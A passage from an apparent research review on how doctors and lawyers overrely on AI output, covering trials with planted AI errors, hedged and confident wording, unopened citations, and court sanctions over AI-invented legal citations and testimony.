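Medical imaging researchers raised the problem of overreliance before LLMs were common in clinics. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to read mammograms with suggestions from what they were told was an AI system. The radiologists assigned each image a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale of suspicion for breast cancer. After ten images with correct suggestions, they read 40 more, 12 of which came with a wrong suggestion. Sánchez recounts that accuracy fell sharply on those 12, and fell most among the least experienced readers.

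Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, ran a similar test with text. Twenty radiology residents read 15 invented breast-imaging reports, each with a line giving the AI's estimate of cancer risk. Each case had two versions, one with a sound estimate and one with a misleading estimate, and each resident saw only one of them. The residents then chose what to do next, such as a biopsy or routine screening.

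| Readers | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues: inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Dratsch and colleagues: moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Dratsch and colleagues: very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |
| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues: early-stage residents | 77.3% | 45.3% |
| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues: advanced residents | 90.7% | 89.3% |

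Experience helped in both studies, but by very different amounts. The very experienced radiologists still got more than half of the misleading cases wrong, while the advanced residents, who were still in training, lost almost no accuracy. The tasks probably explain much of the difference. Mammograms are ambiguous, so a suggestion can change how a radiologist reads one. The residents had written findings, and those who had completed a breast-imaging rotation could see that a low risk estimate did not fit the description of a tumour.

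Confidence ratings support that explanation. On a scale of 1 to 5, advanced residents gave the right estimates a median of 5 and the wrong ones a median of 1, while early-stage residents gave the right ones a 4 and the wrong ones a 3. The early-stage residents were slightly suspicious of the wrong estimates but often followed them. In cancer cases, their share of correct decisions fell from 92% to 48% when the AI suggested a low risk. Each group had only ten people, and an LLM had written the cases, so the finding that advanced residents almost always resisted wrong estimates needs to be replicated on real reports.

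Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a study with a similar result. Physicians' diagnostic accuracy held steady even when an AI gave wrong advice with a convincing rationale, while medical students deferred to it more. In the study from Pakistan, by contrast, qualified doctors lost accuracy. Experience could explain the difference, since the physicians who held steady were experienced primary care doctors, whereas Qazi and colleagues required only a medical degree, registration and the AI course. The cases could also have differed in difficulty. Either way, it is too broad to say that doctors follow wrong AI advice.

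More important for document review, experience mainly helps people catch errors that look implausible. An experienced doctor can reject a diagnosis that does not fit the symptoms, but cannot tell from experience whether Doyle had her gallbladder removed in 2016, because both answers are medically ordinary. Experience would help somewhat with the warfarin entry, if the doctor knows that cardiologists often replace warfarin with newer drugs and thinks to look for a change. Similarly, an experienced lawyer reading the Lindqvist agreement might think a $20 million liability cap is high for a box supplier, but the 90-day notice period looks normal even though it is wrong.

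### Explanations beside a wrong answer

One proposed safeguard is to show the reader why the AI reached its answer. Medical Xpress' *Study finds clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* (2023) describes a trial in which Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested this with hospital clinicians who assessed patients in acute respiratory failure. The clinicians' diagnoses were 73.0% accurate without AI, and advice from a deliberately biased model lowered that by 11.3 percentage points. One such model was biased towards diagnosing pneumonia in patients aged 80 or older.

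Other clinicians saw the biased advice with an explanation, a chest X-ray highlighting the areas that had influenced the model. The highlighting could reveal the bias by marking something irrelevant to the diagnosis, such as low bone density. The clinicians' accuracy still fell by 9.1 points from the baseline, and the 2.3-point improvement over unexplained advice was not statistically significant.

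This trial included a comparison with no AI advice, which Qazi and colleagues lacked. It shows that wrong AI advice can leave clinicians worse off than no advice, at least for this task and this kind of model. However, its explanations were pictures of a model's internal workings, which few clinicians have learned to read. Such pictures are quite different from a link to the note where a drug was prescribed.

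In a later study, Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected 3,855 diagnostic decisions from 257 medical students. Adding explanations raised accuracy by 6.3 points when the AI was right, which was 73% of the time, and lowered it by 4.9 points when the AI was wrong. Weighted by how often each occurred, these effects give a net gain of about 3.3 points. The gain came from students following the AI more, with no sign that they had become better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. Explanations would do more harm than good if the AI were wrong in more than about 56% of cases, or at a lower error rate if following a wrong answer did more damage than missing a right one.

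*Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* used full admission records, which makes it more relevant to chart review. Physicians answered, saw an LLM's response and answered again, then saw the model's written reasoning and answered a third time. When the response was biased, their second answers often stayed the same or got worse, and seeing the reasoning did not reduce the effect. The physicians tended to rate the biased responses as neutral or negative, so they had some sense that the responses were poor. The estimates are too imprecise to say how large the effect was.

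### When the evidence is in plain view

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) reports two experiments, with 223 physicians recruited online, that tested whether clinicians correct an AI once they can see it failing. The physicians imagined treating a fictitious rare disease, Lyndsay syndrome, with a drug still in development. They saw 60 patients one at a time. An AI had classed half of them as having high sensitivity to the drug and half as having low sensitivity. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and then learned whether the patient had recovered.

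The AI's labels were unrelated to whether patients recovered or how well the drug worked. In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, with 118 physicians, the drug had no effect, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each type of patient from 0 to 100. The correct ratings were 50 for both types in the first experiment and 0 for both in the second.

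| | "Highly sensitive" patients | "Low sensitivity" patients | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: received the drug | 89.3% | 55.7% | |
| Experiment 1: rated effectiveness | 69.5 | 51.0 | 50 |
| Experiment 2: received the drug | 78.3% | 36.8% | |
| Experiment 2: rated effectiveness | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

The physicians followed the labels in both experiments. In the first, they withheld an effective drug from about 13 of the 30 patients labelled as having low sensitivity, which meant six or seven fewer recoveries per physician. In the second, they came to believe that a drug with no effect worked. Neither their general attitude to AI nor their belief about this system's reliability measurably affected whom they treated, which is further evidence that beliefs about AI predict reliance poorly.

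The ratings from the first experiment suggest why the error persisted. The physicians' average rating for "low sensitivity" patients was almost exactly right. They had treated just over half of those patients, so they saw many outcomes both with and without the drug. Because of the label, they treated all but about three of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients, which left them almost no untreated patients to compare with and little chance to see that the label was wrong. Something similar could happen in chart review, because a doctor who believes a summary opens fewer notes and so has fewer chances to learn that it is wrong.

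The physicians in the experiments knew nothing about a patient beyond the label, and nothing about how the AI had produced it or whether anyone had validated it, so Vinas and colleagues caution against applying the results to real decisions. The experiments also had no comparison group that received the same labels from a human source. However, an earlier version found the same pattern among members of the public when the researchers did not present the classification as AI-based. This favours Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu's view that any plausible source can mislead.

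### Workload, rare errors and the open record

Participants in these trials had more time than many doctors have. Qazi and colleagues allowed an average of 12.5 minutes per vignette, and the physicians in the chart-review study took about ten minutes per patient, without interruption. A doctor with patients waiting would probably check less. But doctors at work also have sources of correction that a vignette lacks, including the patient. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial in real clinics, compared the notes of physicians who had a chatbot's help with those of physicians who did not. A classifier could barely tell the two sets apart, which is good evidence against wholesale copying. However, the classifier would not detect one wrong allergy or dose among hundreds of ordinary notes.

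The trials also contain far more errors than a good current system produces. The AI was wrong in half of the vignettes for Qazi's second group, in 30% of the later mammograms and in 22% of the message drafts. The leading legal system in Artificial Analysis' benchmark made about one serious hallucination in 33 tasks. Rarer errors mean less total harm. If reviewers miss two-thirds of errors and 22% of drafts are faulty, about 15% of all drafts go out wrong. If only 1% are faulty, at most 1% go out wrong, even if the reviewer accepts everything. But a reviewer who has seen 50 good summaries in a row has little reason to read the next one closely. F may therefore well be higher in practice than in a trial where errors appear every few minutes, and the trials' estimates of F should not be applied to a hospital unadjusted.

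The largest gap is that neither study combined planted errors with a full record. Qazi's physicians faced planted errors, but their vignettes had no underlying notes in which to look up a disputed fact. Verma's physicians had the whole record, without planted errors. Doyle's admitting doctor has 412 notes, a summary that may be wrong in one or two places, and a few minutes to decide which notes to open. Neither study measured how often a doctor in that position would open the right one.

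## What is known about lawyers

Most of the evidence on lawyers comes from court decisions about filings that contained AI-invented material. Damien Charlotin, who teaches legal data analysis at HEC Paris, collects these decisions in a public database called *AI Hallucination Cases*. It held 1,455 cases on 17 May 2026. Robert (2026) reports in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* that it held 2,334 by late November.

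### What the count includes

A case generally enters the database only if a court or tribunal found or implied that someone had relied on invented material. Most entries concern citations of cases that don't exist, but Charlotin also records false quotations and misrepresentations of real decisions. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) reports that most of the people involved were representing themselves, so the total does not show how many lawyers were careless.

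The best-known early case is *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), in which lawyers with a limited subscription to legal research services used ChatGPT to find precedents for an injury claim against an airline. At least six of the decisions they cited did not exist. When the court and the other side questioned the citations, the lawyers submitted what they said were copies of the opinions, but ChatGPT had generated those too. The judge imposed a $5,000 penalty and ordered them to write to every judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion.

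The number of new cases seems to be falling. Robert gives 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth up to late November. Charlotin attributes most of the decline to better models and tools. This is plausible, but some of the decline may only reflect the time it takes him to find cases. Subtracting the last three quarters from the November total leaves about 1,406 cases up to the end of March. A steady pace through the second quarter would have added about 225 by mid-May, but the database then held only 49 more. If the quarterly counts use decision dates, Charlotin probably found well over a hundred of the cases decided before mid-May after that date, and the counts for the latest quarters will grow in the same way.

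If the decline is real, the error rate has probably fallen faster than the count, because more lawyers now use AI. Hicks cites a survey in which 96% of summer associates (law students working at firms for the summer) said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier.

Nobody can calculate how often filings prepared with AI contain invented material, because nobody knows how many such filings there are. The third quarter's 376 cases would be 3.8% of 10,000 filings but 0.04% of a million. Charlotin told Robert that he doesn't think there are that many cases, all things considered. He has built an automated reference checker, so he has no obvious motive to play the problem down. But his database includes only cases in which a court found invented material and wrote about it, so it misses errors that went unnoticed.

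Courts also find some errors much more easily than others. Anyone with access to a legal database can discover that a cited case doesn't exist. A false statement about the Lindqvist agreement would go to a client in a private report, and only someone who opened the agreement could notice it. The error might never reach a judge, or might do so only years later, if the buyer sued over the liability cap. The court record therefore contains a lot about failures of legal research and very little about those of document review.

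### A murder appeal with invented witnesses

A New Mexico case from 2026 is an exception. Stephen Aarons, a defence lawyer, took on the appeal of Oscar Sandoval, who had received a life sentence for murdering the mother of his children. *ChatGPT invented fake police testimony in murder appeal* (Scarcella, 2026) reports that Aarons gave ChatGPT a computer-generated transcript of the trial and other case materials, and presumed it would produce "a bulletproof summary". He then filed a brief that contained invented testimony.

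Bot Mutiny's *New Mexico Supreme Court Holds Lawyer in Contempt Over ChatGPT Brief* (2026) reports the errors the court listed in its order. They fall into three groups, which differ in how hard they would have been to catch.

| Error | What the brief contained | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Invented witnesses | Four people, two of them police officers | Search the transcript for their names |
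| False testimony from real people | A man's account of threats from Sandoval, his wife's account of the same threats, and a description of the gunman's clothes and appearance | Read what those people said at the trial |
| Misrepresented law | Two real decisions of the New Mexico Supreme Court | Read the decisions |

The invented witnesses were the easiest to catch. One failed search for a name proves little, because a machine-made transcript may misspell it, but four missing witnesses should have made anyone suspicious. The false testimony attributed to real people is closer to the errors in Margaret Doyle's history, because a search would have found the name and seemed to confirm the statement, and only reading the testimony would have exposed the error.

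Some of the content should also have looked odd even without a search. Sandoval's own lawyer had filed a brief containing damaging testimony that Sandoval had threatened someone.

Aarons told the justices, "I didn't check the transcript against the summary of proceedings" (Olaque, 2026, *New Mexico Supreme Court finds attorney in contempt of court*). He told Reuters that he hadn't understood how far AI could "hallucinate" facts. He had used ChatGPT to summarise the trial when he agreed to take the appeal, which suggests that he had not been at the trial. If so, like Doyle's admitting doctor, he had no memory of events to compare with the summary.

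In September 2026 the court held Aarons in contempt, ordered him to pay $5,000 and referred him to the state's disciplinary board. It also struck all the briefs in the appeal and appointed a public defender, so the argument for Sandoval has to start again. According to Bot Mutiny, Aarons had not told his client about the false statements or the contempt proceedings.

The case shows that an LLM summary of a trial record can be badly wrong and that a lawyer can file it without checking it against the record. It doesn't show how common this is, or whether Aarons would have checked a junior colleague's summary more carefully. But a colleague would have been much less likely to invent four witnesses, so not checking is riskier when an LLM writes the summary.

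### Invented citations on both sides

In the Mississippi case, the lawyers failed at legal research. Tom Withers, himself a lawyer, was in a dispute with the city of Aberdeen over fees for his work in another case. Each side had one lawyer from out of state and one who practised mainly in Mississippi. Mississippi Free Press' *AI Hallucinations Prompt Mississippi Judge to Boot All Lawyers From Case* (2026) describes what each of the four did:

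- Withers' lawyer from Louisiana used an AI tool to draft a filing.
- The city's lawyer from Texas did her research with an AI tool that her firm had begun using about three months earlier.
- Withers' Mississippi lawyer signed without checking the sources.
- The city's Mississippi lawyer let his Texan colleague sign for him, also without checking.

Judge Sharion Aycock raised the problem herself in December 2025, after the court couldn't find some of the cited cases. Each side had good reason to check the other's citations, since exposing a fake one would have helped its own case. Apparently neither side checked, or at least neither told the court. It is therefore risky to assume that opposing lawyers will catch what a lawyer misses.

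Both Mississippi lawyers testified that they don't use AI in their own practices, but they accepted AI errors because the errors were in a colleague's draft. This fits Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu's argument that a person can be misled by any plausible source, human or machine. It also means that a firm can't measure its exposure to AI errors by asking its lawyers whether they use AI.

A specialised tool did not help the Texan lawyer. She first told the court that the software was designed only for Texas, then said it covered Mississippi too. Aycock found that she had known it was not designed to produce Mississippi case law and had used it in bad faith. Tools that search real legal sources can still hallucinate. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in such tools, although models have improved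 since.

A written policy did not help either. The Texan lawyer was a partner in a firm whose rules required its lawyers to verify AI output independently, and Aycock called her disregard of those rules "particularly egregious".

The Louisiana lawyer testified in January 2026 that she hadn't known AI could invent sources, and she apologised. In March, a Louisiana bankruptcy court sanctioned her over AI hallucinations in another case. Mississippi Free Press reports that she had submitted those filings two months after her apology. Ignorance therefore can't explain the later errors, though it might explain the first ones.

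In June, Judge Aycock removed all four lawyers from the case. She also cancelled the trial and fined each lawyer between $1,000 and $3,500, according to 404 Media's *Judge Learns Lawyers on Both Sides of Case Used AI, Cancels Trial*. The fines totalled $8,000, and the two out-of-state lawyers may not practise in that court for two years, according to Mealey's *Judge Boots 4 Lawyers From Case After Both Sides Caught Misusing AI* (2026).

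All five lawyers in the two cases admitted that they had not checked the citations, whereas it was unclear whether the physicians in the simulation with AI-drafted patient messages had checked the drafts. But courts see mostly lawyers who never checked, because a lawyer who looks up a non-existent case will almost always discover the problem and remove the citation. The well-known cases provide little evidence of how often lawyers check a source but misjudge whether it supports a statement, which is a different kind of mistake.

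### Experiments with law students

Unlike court decisions, experiments can compare people who use AI with people who don't. In *AI-Powered Lawyering*, Schwarcz and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned upper-level law students to do six legal tasks with OpenAI's o1-preview, with Vincent AI or with no AI. Vincent AI is a legal product that retrieves legal sources before it answers. The other tool, o1-preview, was an early reasoning model, a type that works through a problem before responding.

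Vincent AI and o1-preview both improved the quality of the students' work and raised productivity in most of the tasks. Where the productivity gains were statistically significant, they ranged from roughly 38% to 115% with Vincent AI and 34% to 140% with o1-preview. Students who used o1-preview submitted more invented material than students without AI, while those who used Vincent AI submitted about as much as students without AI.

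The hallucinations in the finished work are wrong statements that students accepted, so the trial captured some overreliance. It did not yield F, the share of wrong statements that people accept, because that also requires the number of wrong statements the tools produced. Suppose the students using one tool handed in three invented cases. They caught none if the tool produced three, but 90% if it produced thirty. The good result for Vincent AI could therefore mean that the tool made few errors or that students were good at removing them. The difference might not matter to a law firm choosing software, but it would matter to one deciding how far to depend on human review.

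Research at the University of Wollongong in Australia describes "verification drift", in which law students who were cautious about AI output at first checked it less carefully as they went on. This would help explain why knowing about hallucinations protects people so poorly. Coursework is a weak guide to practice, however, because a lawyer who submits a fake citation risks a fine, a suspension and harm to a client rather than a bad mark, and so might stay careful for longer. The Louisiana lawyer's second set of filings shows that even a public hearing doesn't guarantee that a lawyer will stay careful.

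### When the AI is more accurate than the lawyer

These failures do not show that lawyers should reject AI output in general. In an October 2025 comparison by Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI models, the AI products scored about 80% for accuracy on US legal research questions and the lawyers scored 71%. The lawyers did better on some of the harder types of question.

Given those scores, a lawyer who overruled the tool at every disagreement would get 71%, nine points lower than one who accepted all its answers, so a lawyer's own opinion is a poor test of whether the tool is right.

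The lawyer adds value by opening the source to settle a disagreement, or by knowing which kinds of question the tool handles badly. To learn which kinds, a lawyer could start with the harder question types in the Vals AI comparison.

The comparison is limited as evidence on reliance because it tested lawyers against AI products, so it could not show how lawyers use an AI's answers. It also tested legal research rather than document review, and a tool that answers questions of law well might still miss the second amendment to the Lindqvist agreement.

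### The missing trial

None of these studies tested whether practising lawyers notice errors planted in AI output about contracts or discovery documents. Physicians missed two-thirds of the faulty message drafts in their test, but lawyers may not miss the same share.

Lawyers might do better than doctors at checking AI output against its sources. A contract's text usually settles what it provides, so a lawyer who reads the relevant clause can be nearly certain about the liability cap. A doctor who reads an old note still has to consider whether it was right and whether anything has changed since. Lawyers also spend much of their training on close reading. However, a report on a 64-page agreement contains many more statements to check than a short message to a patient, and the lawyers in New Mexico and Mississippi did not open sources that would have settled the matter.

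A trial to find out would not have to be very large. Bednar and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial at the University of Minnesota in which about 100 law students used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Researchers could instead recruit 100 practising lawyers and give each of them the full text of a contract like Lindqvist's and an AI report on it with four planted errors. If the lawyers missed two-thirds of the 400 chances to catch an error, the estimated miss rate would be accurate to within about five percentage points, or somewhat more because some lawyers are more careful than others. Recording which correct statements the lawyers rejected would also give H, and logging which clauses they opened would show whether those who missed an error had looked at the relevant clause.

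## How confident wording and unopened citations change belief

Suppose the report on the Lindqvist agreement gives the liability cap as $20 million and cites clause 9, which the lawyer has not opened. The lawyer can then judge the statement only by how well it reads, how detailed it is, how certain it sounds and whether it has a citation. Several experiments have measured how much these features increase belief. Nearly all the participants were lay people answering general or medical questions, so the results are better evidence that these features increase belief than of how strongly they would affect a doctor or a lawyer.

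### Fluency and length

Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, took 150 patient questions from HealthTap, a website where registered doctors reply, and generated a second set of answers with GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. Four physicians rated the AI answers for accuracy. In the main experiment, 96 lay people each read ten questions with answers, without knowing whether a doctor or GPT-3 had written each answer.

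| | Doctors' answers | More accurate AI answers | Less accurate AI answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Trustworthiness (1 to 5) | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Understood the answer (1 to 5) | 3.97 | 4.58 | 4.48 |

Participants accepted 95% of the better AI answers and 87% of the worse ones, so they distinguished the two poorly (d′ of about 0.5). In a separate experiment, people guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer. They were right about half the time and were roughly as confident when wrong as when right.

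The AI answers might have done well because they were more polished. The doctors were typing replies on a forum, and one published example misspells "circulation" and leaves a bracket open. Participants found the AI answers easier to understand, whether or not they were accurate. Length does not explain the result, since all three groups of answers averaged between 40 and 47 words.

The finding is weaker than the paper's title suggests. An answer counted as less accurate if three of the four physicians marked it "maybe", so accepting it was not always a mistake. Those physicians also knew that an AI had written the answers. Shekar and colleagues found that physicians rated the AI answers below the doctors' only if they knew which were which.

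The same paper cites a study of legal advice in which human-like explanations did not significantly raise trust on their own, but did when combined with accurate AI advice. This is somewhat reassuring, though the study concerns advice on legal decisions rather than reports on documents.

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, directly examined the length of explanations. An LLM assigns a probability to each answer it could give, and this internal confidence is a fair guide to whether the answer is right, but readers normally see only the text. The researchers showed 301 people answers with explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, and asked them to estimate the chance that each answer was right.

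They scored these estimates by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing scores 0.5. The models' internal confidence scored 0.75 to 0.78, while readers who saw the models' ordinary explanations scored 0.59 to 0.60. Under the bell-curve assumptions behind d′, these scores correspond to a d′ of about 1 for the models and 0.3 for the readers. The readers therefore did not get most of the information about errors that the models' internal confidence contained.

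Readers also overestimated how often the models were right on multiple-choice questions, partly because of the study's design. The researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time, and participants had no particular reason to expect so many errors. Readers' poor ability to tell right answers from wrong ones is a more solid result, because it was measured with AUC, which does not depend on the share of right answers.

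In a second experiment, some answers had a long explanation (typically 64 to 115 words), some a short one (24 to 34 words), and some only a statement of certainty. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers but no better at telling right ones from wrong ones. The AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for a statement of certainty alone.

Those participants mostly lacked the knowledge to test an explanation. A lawyer who opens clause 9 could get more out of a long explanation of how the cap works, because it contains more claims to check against the clause.

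### Stated certainty

People rely much less on answers that express doubt. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on trivia answers that opened with different phrases. They relied on answers opening with "I'm not sure, maybe it's" 4% of the time and on those opening with "I'm completely sure it's" 92% of the time. Small changes in wording also mattered. Reliance was 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's" and 84% for "I'm pretty confident it's".

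Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, tested whether such hedges reduce overreliance. They asked 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any resources. Most participants also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which the researchers adapted from Microsoft's Copilot. The AI was right on four questions and wrong on four. For one group, half of the answers opened with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". For another, the hedge was impersonal, such as "It's not clear, but it seems".

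| What participants saw | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI answers | 77.9% | 64.7% |
| AI answers, never hedged | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| First-person group: unhedged answers | 92.2% | 43.6% |
| First-person group: hedged answers | 89.2% | 52.0% |
| Impersonal group: unhedged answers | 94.8% | 32.8% |
| Impersonal group: hedged answers | 83.1% | 48.0% |

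Overall, people who never saw a hedge answered 63.9% of questions correctly, compared with 72.8% for the group shown first-person hedges. The group shown impersonal hedges scored 67.9%, which was not a statistically significant improvement over no hedge. Even with a first-person hedge, participants followed 48% of the AI's wrong answers.

Kim and colleagues attached the hedges at random, so a hedge didn't indicate whether an answer was wrong. Accuracy probably rose because the hedges prompted people to check for themselves. In the first-person group, participants reported doing their own internet search for 34.1% of hedged answers and 23.0% of unhedged ones. People without AI answers searched for 92.9% of questions. They were also the most accurate, at 74.2%, and finished faster than people with unhedged AI answers. These results show how readily people accept a finished answer instead of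 searching. They are not an argument against using current tools, which are far more accurate than the study's AI, which was wrong half the time.

Hedging answers at random would make much less sense with an accurate tool. Within the first-person group, a hedge raised accuracy by 8.4 points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by 3.0 points when the AI was right. If both kinds of mistake matter equally, random hedging helps only when the AI is wrong more than about a quarter of the time. This threshold is rough because the figures come from an exploratory analysis.

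A hedge is useful only if it appears where the model is likely to be wrong. Steyvers and colleagues simulated this by keeping only the responses in which the stated certainty matched the model's internal confidence. With those responses, readers estimated the model's chance of being right more accurately and were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve, because they could tell when to doubt the model but didn't know the correct answer themselves. Margaret Doyle's doctor, by contrast, can check the scan report if the history contains "ejection fraction possibly 55%".

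Even hedges that match a model's confidence would miss some errors, since a model may assign high confidence to the claim that Doyle takes warfarin when an old note lists the drug. Developers also have a commercial reason to leave hedges out. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, participants' willingness to use the system fell from 3.25 to 2.91 out of 5 when it hedged in the first person.

Confidence labels have the same problem if they do not track accuracy. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed 5,151 US adults one screenshot each of a chatbot answering a question about gardening, physics or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Some answers were wrong, including one that gave a starting dose five times too high. Most screenshots also signalled high or low confidence, regardless of whether the answer was right. People rated high-confidence answers 3.77 out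 of 5 for accuracy and low-confidence ones 3.62. The ratings for right and wrong answers were also 3.77 and 3.62. The confidence signal therefore affected belief as much as actual accuracy did, although both effects were small.

After the researchers told participants whether the answer was right, the type of indicator no longer affected trust. That is little reassurance for document review, where nobody tells doctors or lawyers whether the answer is right and they often act on their first impression.

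Readers may also understand "confidence" in different ways. In eight interviews by Warren and colleagues, participants variously took it to mean the probability of being right, the share of the answer that was accurate, or how closely the answer followed its source. A confidence label is meant to guide checking, but one participant thought high confidence meant that the AI had already checked the answer, and said, "So I wouldn't need to do that."

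### Citations that nobody opens

A citation lets readers check an answer, but it can also reassure readers who never open it. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) explains this with the philosopher Annette Baier's idea that trusting someone means not monitoring them. For example, a customer who trusts a mechanic leaves the car and doesn't watch the repair. On this view, people should trust cited answers more than uncited ones because they have the chance to check them, but they should have less trust in answers whose citations they do check, because checking is a sign of doubt.

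To test this, the researchers recruited 303 people online. Each person asked ten questions of their own, and ChatGPT answered in up to three sentences. Participants saw zero, one or five citations, shown as bracketed numbers. Some saw valid citations, found through a web search for pages relevant to the finished answer, while others saw random ones taken from earlier participants' questions. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10.

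| Citations | Mean trust | Participants who checked at least one |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.73 | – |
| One | 8.10 | 24 of 96 |
| Five | 8.17 | 59 of 101 |

Participants trusted answers with citations more, but five citations raised trust no more than one did. The study counted a citation as checked if a participant moved the mouse over its number to reveal the web address. Participants did this for 193 of the 1,976 cited answers (9.8%), so they opened sources for at most about one answer in ten. The stakes were low, and someone reviewing a medical record would presumably check more.

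Ding and colleagues conclude that even random citations raised trust, but their evidence is weak. After adjustment for demographics, valid citations raised trust by 0.39 points compared with no citations. The effect of random citations was 0.27 points smaller, a gain of about 0.13. The paper reports no direct test of all random citations against none, and a rough calculation from the spread of the ratings suggests that a gain this small could be due to chance. Ding and colleagues also treat each person's ten ratings as independent, which makes all of their results look more certain than they are.

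The higher trust in valid citations is also puzzling, because valid and random citations looked identical until someone moved the mouse over them. For checking to explain the whole 0.27-point gap, trust would have had to fall by nearly three points in the tenth of answers where people checked a random citation. But those answers averaged 7.55, only about 0.6 below the average for all cited answers, and people who checked a random citation did not trust later answers less. Much of the gap between valid and random citations is therefore probably due to chance. People were most likely responding to the bracketed number itself, which raised trust by roughly 0.3 or 0.4 points out of ten.

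Checking was associated with lower trust, as the theory predicts, but either could have caused the other, as in the Romanian survey of hospital staff.

People may also count a glance at a citation as a check. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, participants said they had used the AI's linked sources for about two-thirds of the questions but clicked a link for only about a third. One explained that if a link's title agreed with the AI's answer, they assumed the answer was right. An interviewee in Warren and colleagues' study said a link made it seem as if the AI had done research. A citation to clause 9 of the Lindqvist agreement might have the same effect, since a heading such as "Limitation of liability" fits a $20 million cap as well as a $2 million one.

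An answer can sound sourced without citing anything. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) analysed 368,644 exchanges from two collections of real chatbot conversations. They found language that invoked an authority, such as "research" or "experts", in 31.9% of answers and a written web address in 1.33%. Answers that appealed to authority were hardly more likely to include an address (correlation 0.03). Both percentages are imprecise, because only about two-thirds of a small sample of detected appeals to authority were genuine and the saved conversations had lost some links that users may have seen. Correcting for the false detections alone would still leave about 16 answers that appealed to authority for every one that included a web address.

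Biswas and Lin also used an LLM to classify each user's next message. Users asked for support or disputed the answer in 28.7% of exchanges, but in the most sceptical tenth of longer conversations, they questioned more than 70% of the answers. The records don't include clicks or outside searches, so some users who seemed to accept an answer may have checked it elsewhere.

Two of their results complicate the laboratory findings. Users asked for support only slightly more often after hedged answers, with the ratio of checking to accepting about 10% higher than for other answers. Users also more often questioned answers that appealed to authority. This counts against any simple claim that authoritative wording stops people from asking questions. It doesn't show that such appeals make people suspicious, because chatbots may use them more on contentious questions.

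### When trusting a cited answer is reasonable

It may be rational to trust a statement more because it has a citation, even an unopened one. Nobody can open every source, and in a textbook or a court judgment a citation is usually a sign of care. If correct statements are more likely than wrong ones to have citations, then the presence of a citation is some evidence that a statement is correct.

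The argument is sound, and its strength depends on how selectively the tool cites. Suppose 90% of a tool's statements are right, and it finds a citation for 95% of its right statements and 50% of its wrong ones. A cited statement is then right about 94% of the time, a modest gain on 90%, while an uncited one is right only about 47% of the time. A missing citation is therefore the more useful signal, and a reader with only ten minutes should check the uncited statements first.

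If the tool attaches a citation to everything, the signal disappears and a cited statement is right 90% of the time, as before. The signal also weakens when software looks for sources after the model has written the answer, as in Ding and colleagues' experiment, because a search can find a page on the same topic even for a wrong answer. If readers reward the number of citations, developers gain by adding more, whether or not the sources are good. Human authors have more reason than ChatGPT to be careful because they can be penalized for false citations, as the lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* were.

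In document review, the inference also works best for invented facts and badly for misread or outdated ones. A tool that must cite a note for every operation may find none for Doyle's gallbladder surgery, and the missing citation would alert the doctor. Misread and outdated facts do have a relevant source, so the wrong liability cap and the warfarin entry would each have a genuine citation that looks just like the citations on correct statements.

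## What an evidence pointer is and what it can establish

An evidence pointer is anything attached to an AI statement that leads the reader to a part of a source that should support it. It may be a citation, a link to a page, a highlighted sentence or a quotation. People trust cited answers slightly more even if they never open the citations, but the argument for using pointers depends on what readers find when they follow them.

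### The argument for pointers

The argument has five premises:

1. Readers cannot tell right output from wrong output by its wording.
2. They cannot redo the whole review themselves.
3. Checking a passage that the tool has located is much cheaper than finding it.
4. People check when checking is cheap.
5. The passage exposes the error.

If all five premises are true, a doctor or lawyer with good pointers can catch most of a tool's mistakes without reading the whole file. Each can be tested, and some are more likely to be true than others.

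There is fairly strong evidence that readers can't reliably judge an answer by its wording. In the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, readers did only slightly better than guessing at telling right answers from wrong ones. Whether readers can redo the review themselves depends on the file. Margaret Doyle's doctor cannot read 412 notes before treating her pneumonia, but the lawyer could read all 64 pages of the Lindqvist agreement if the client would pay for it.

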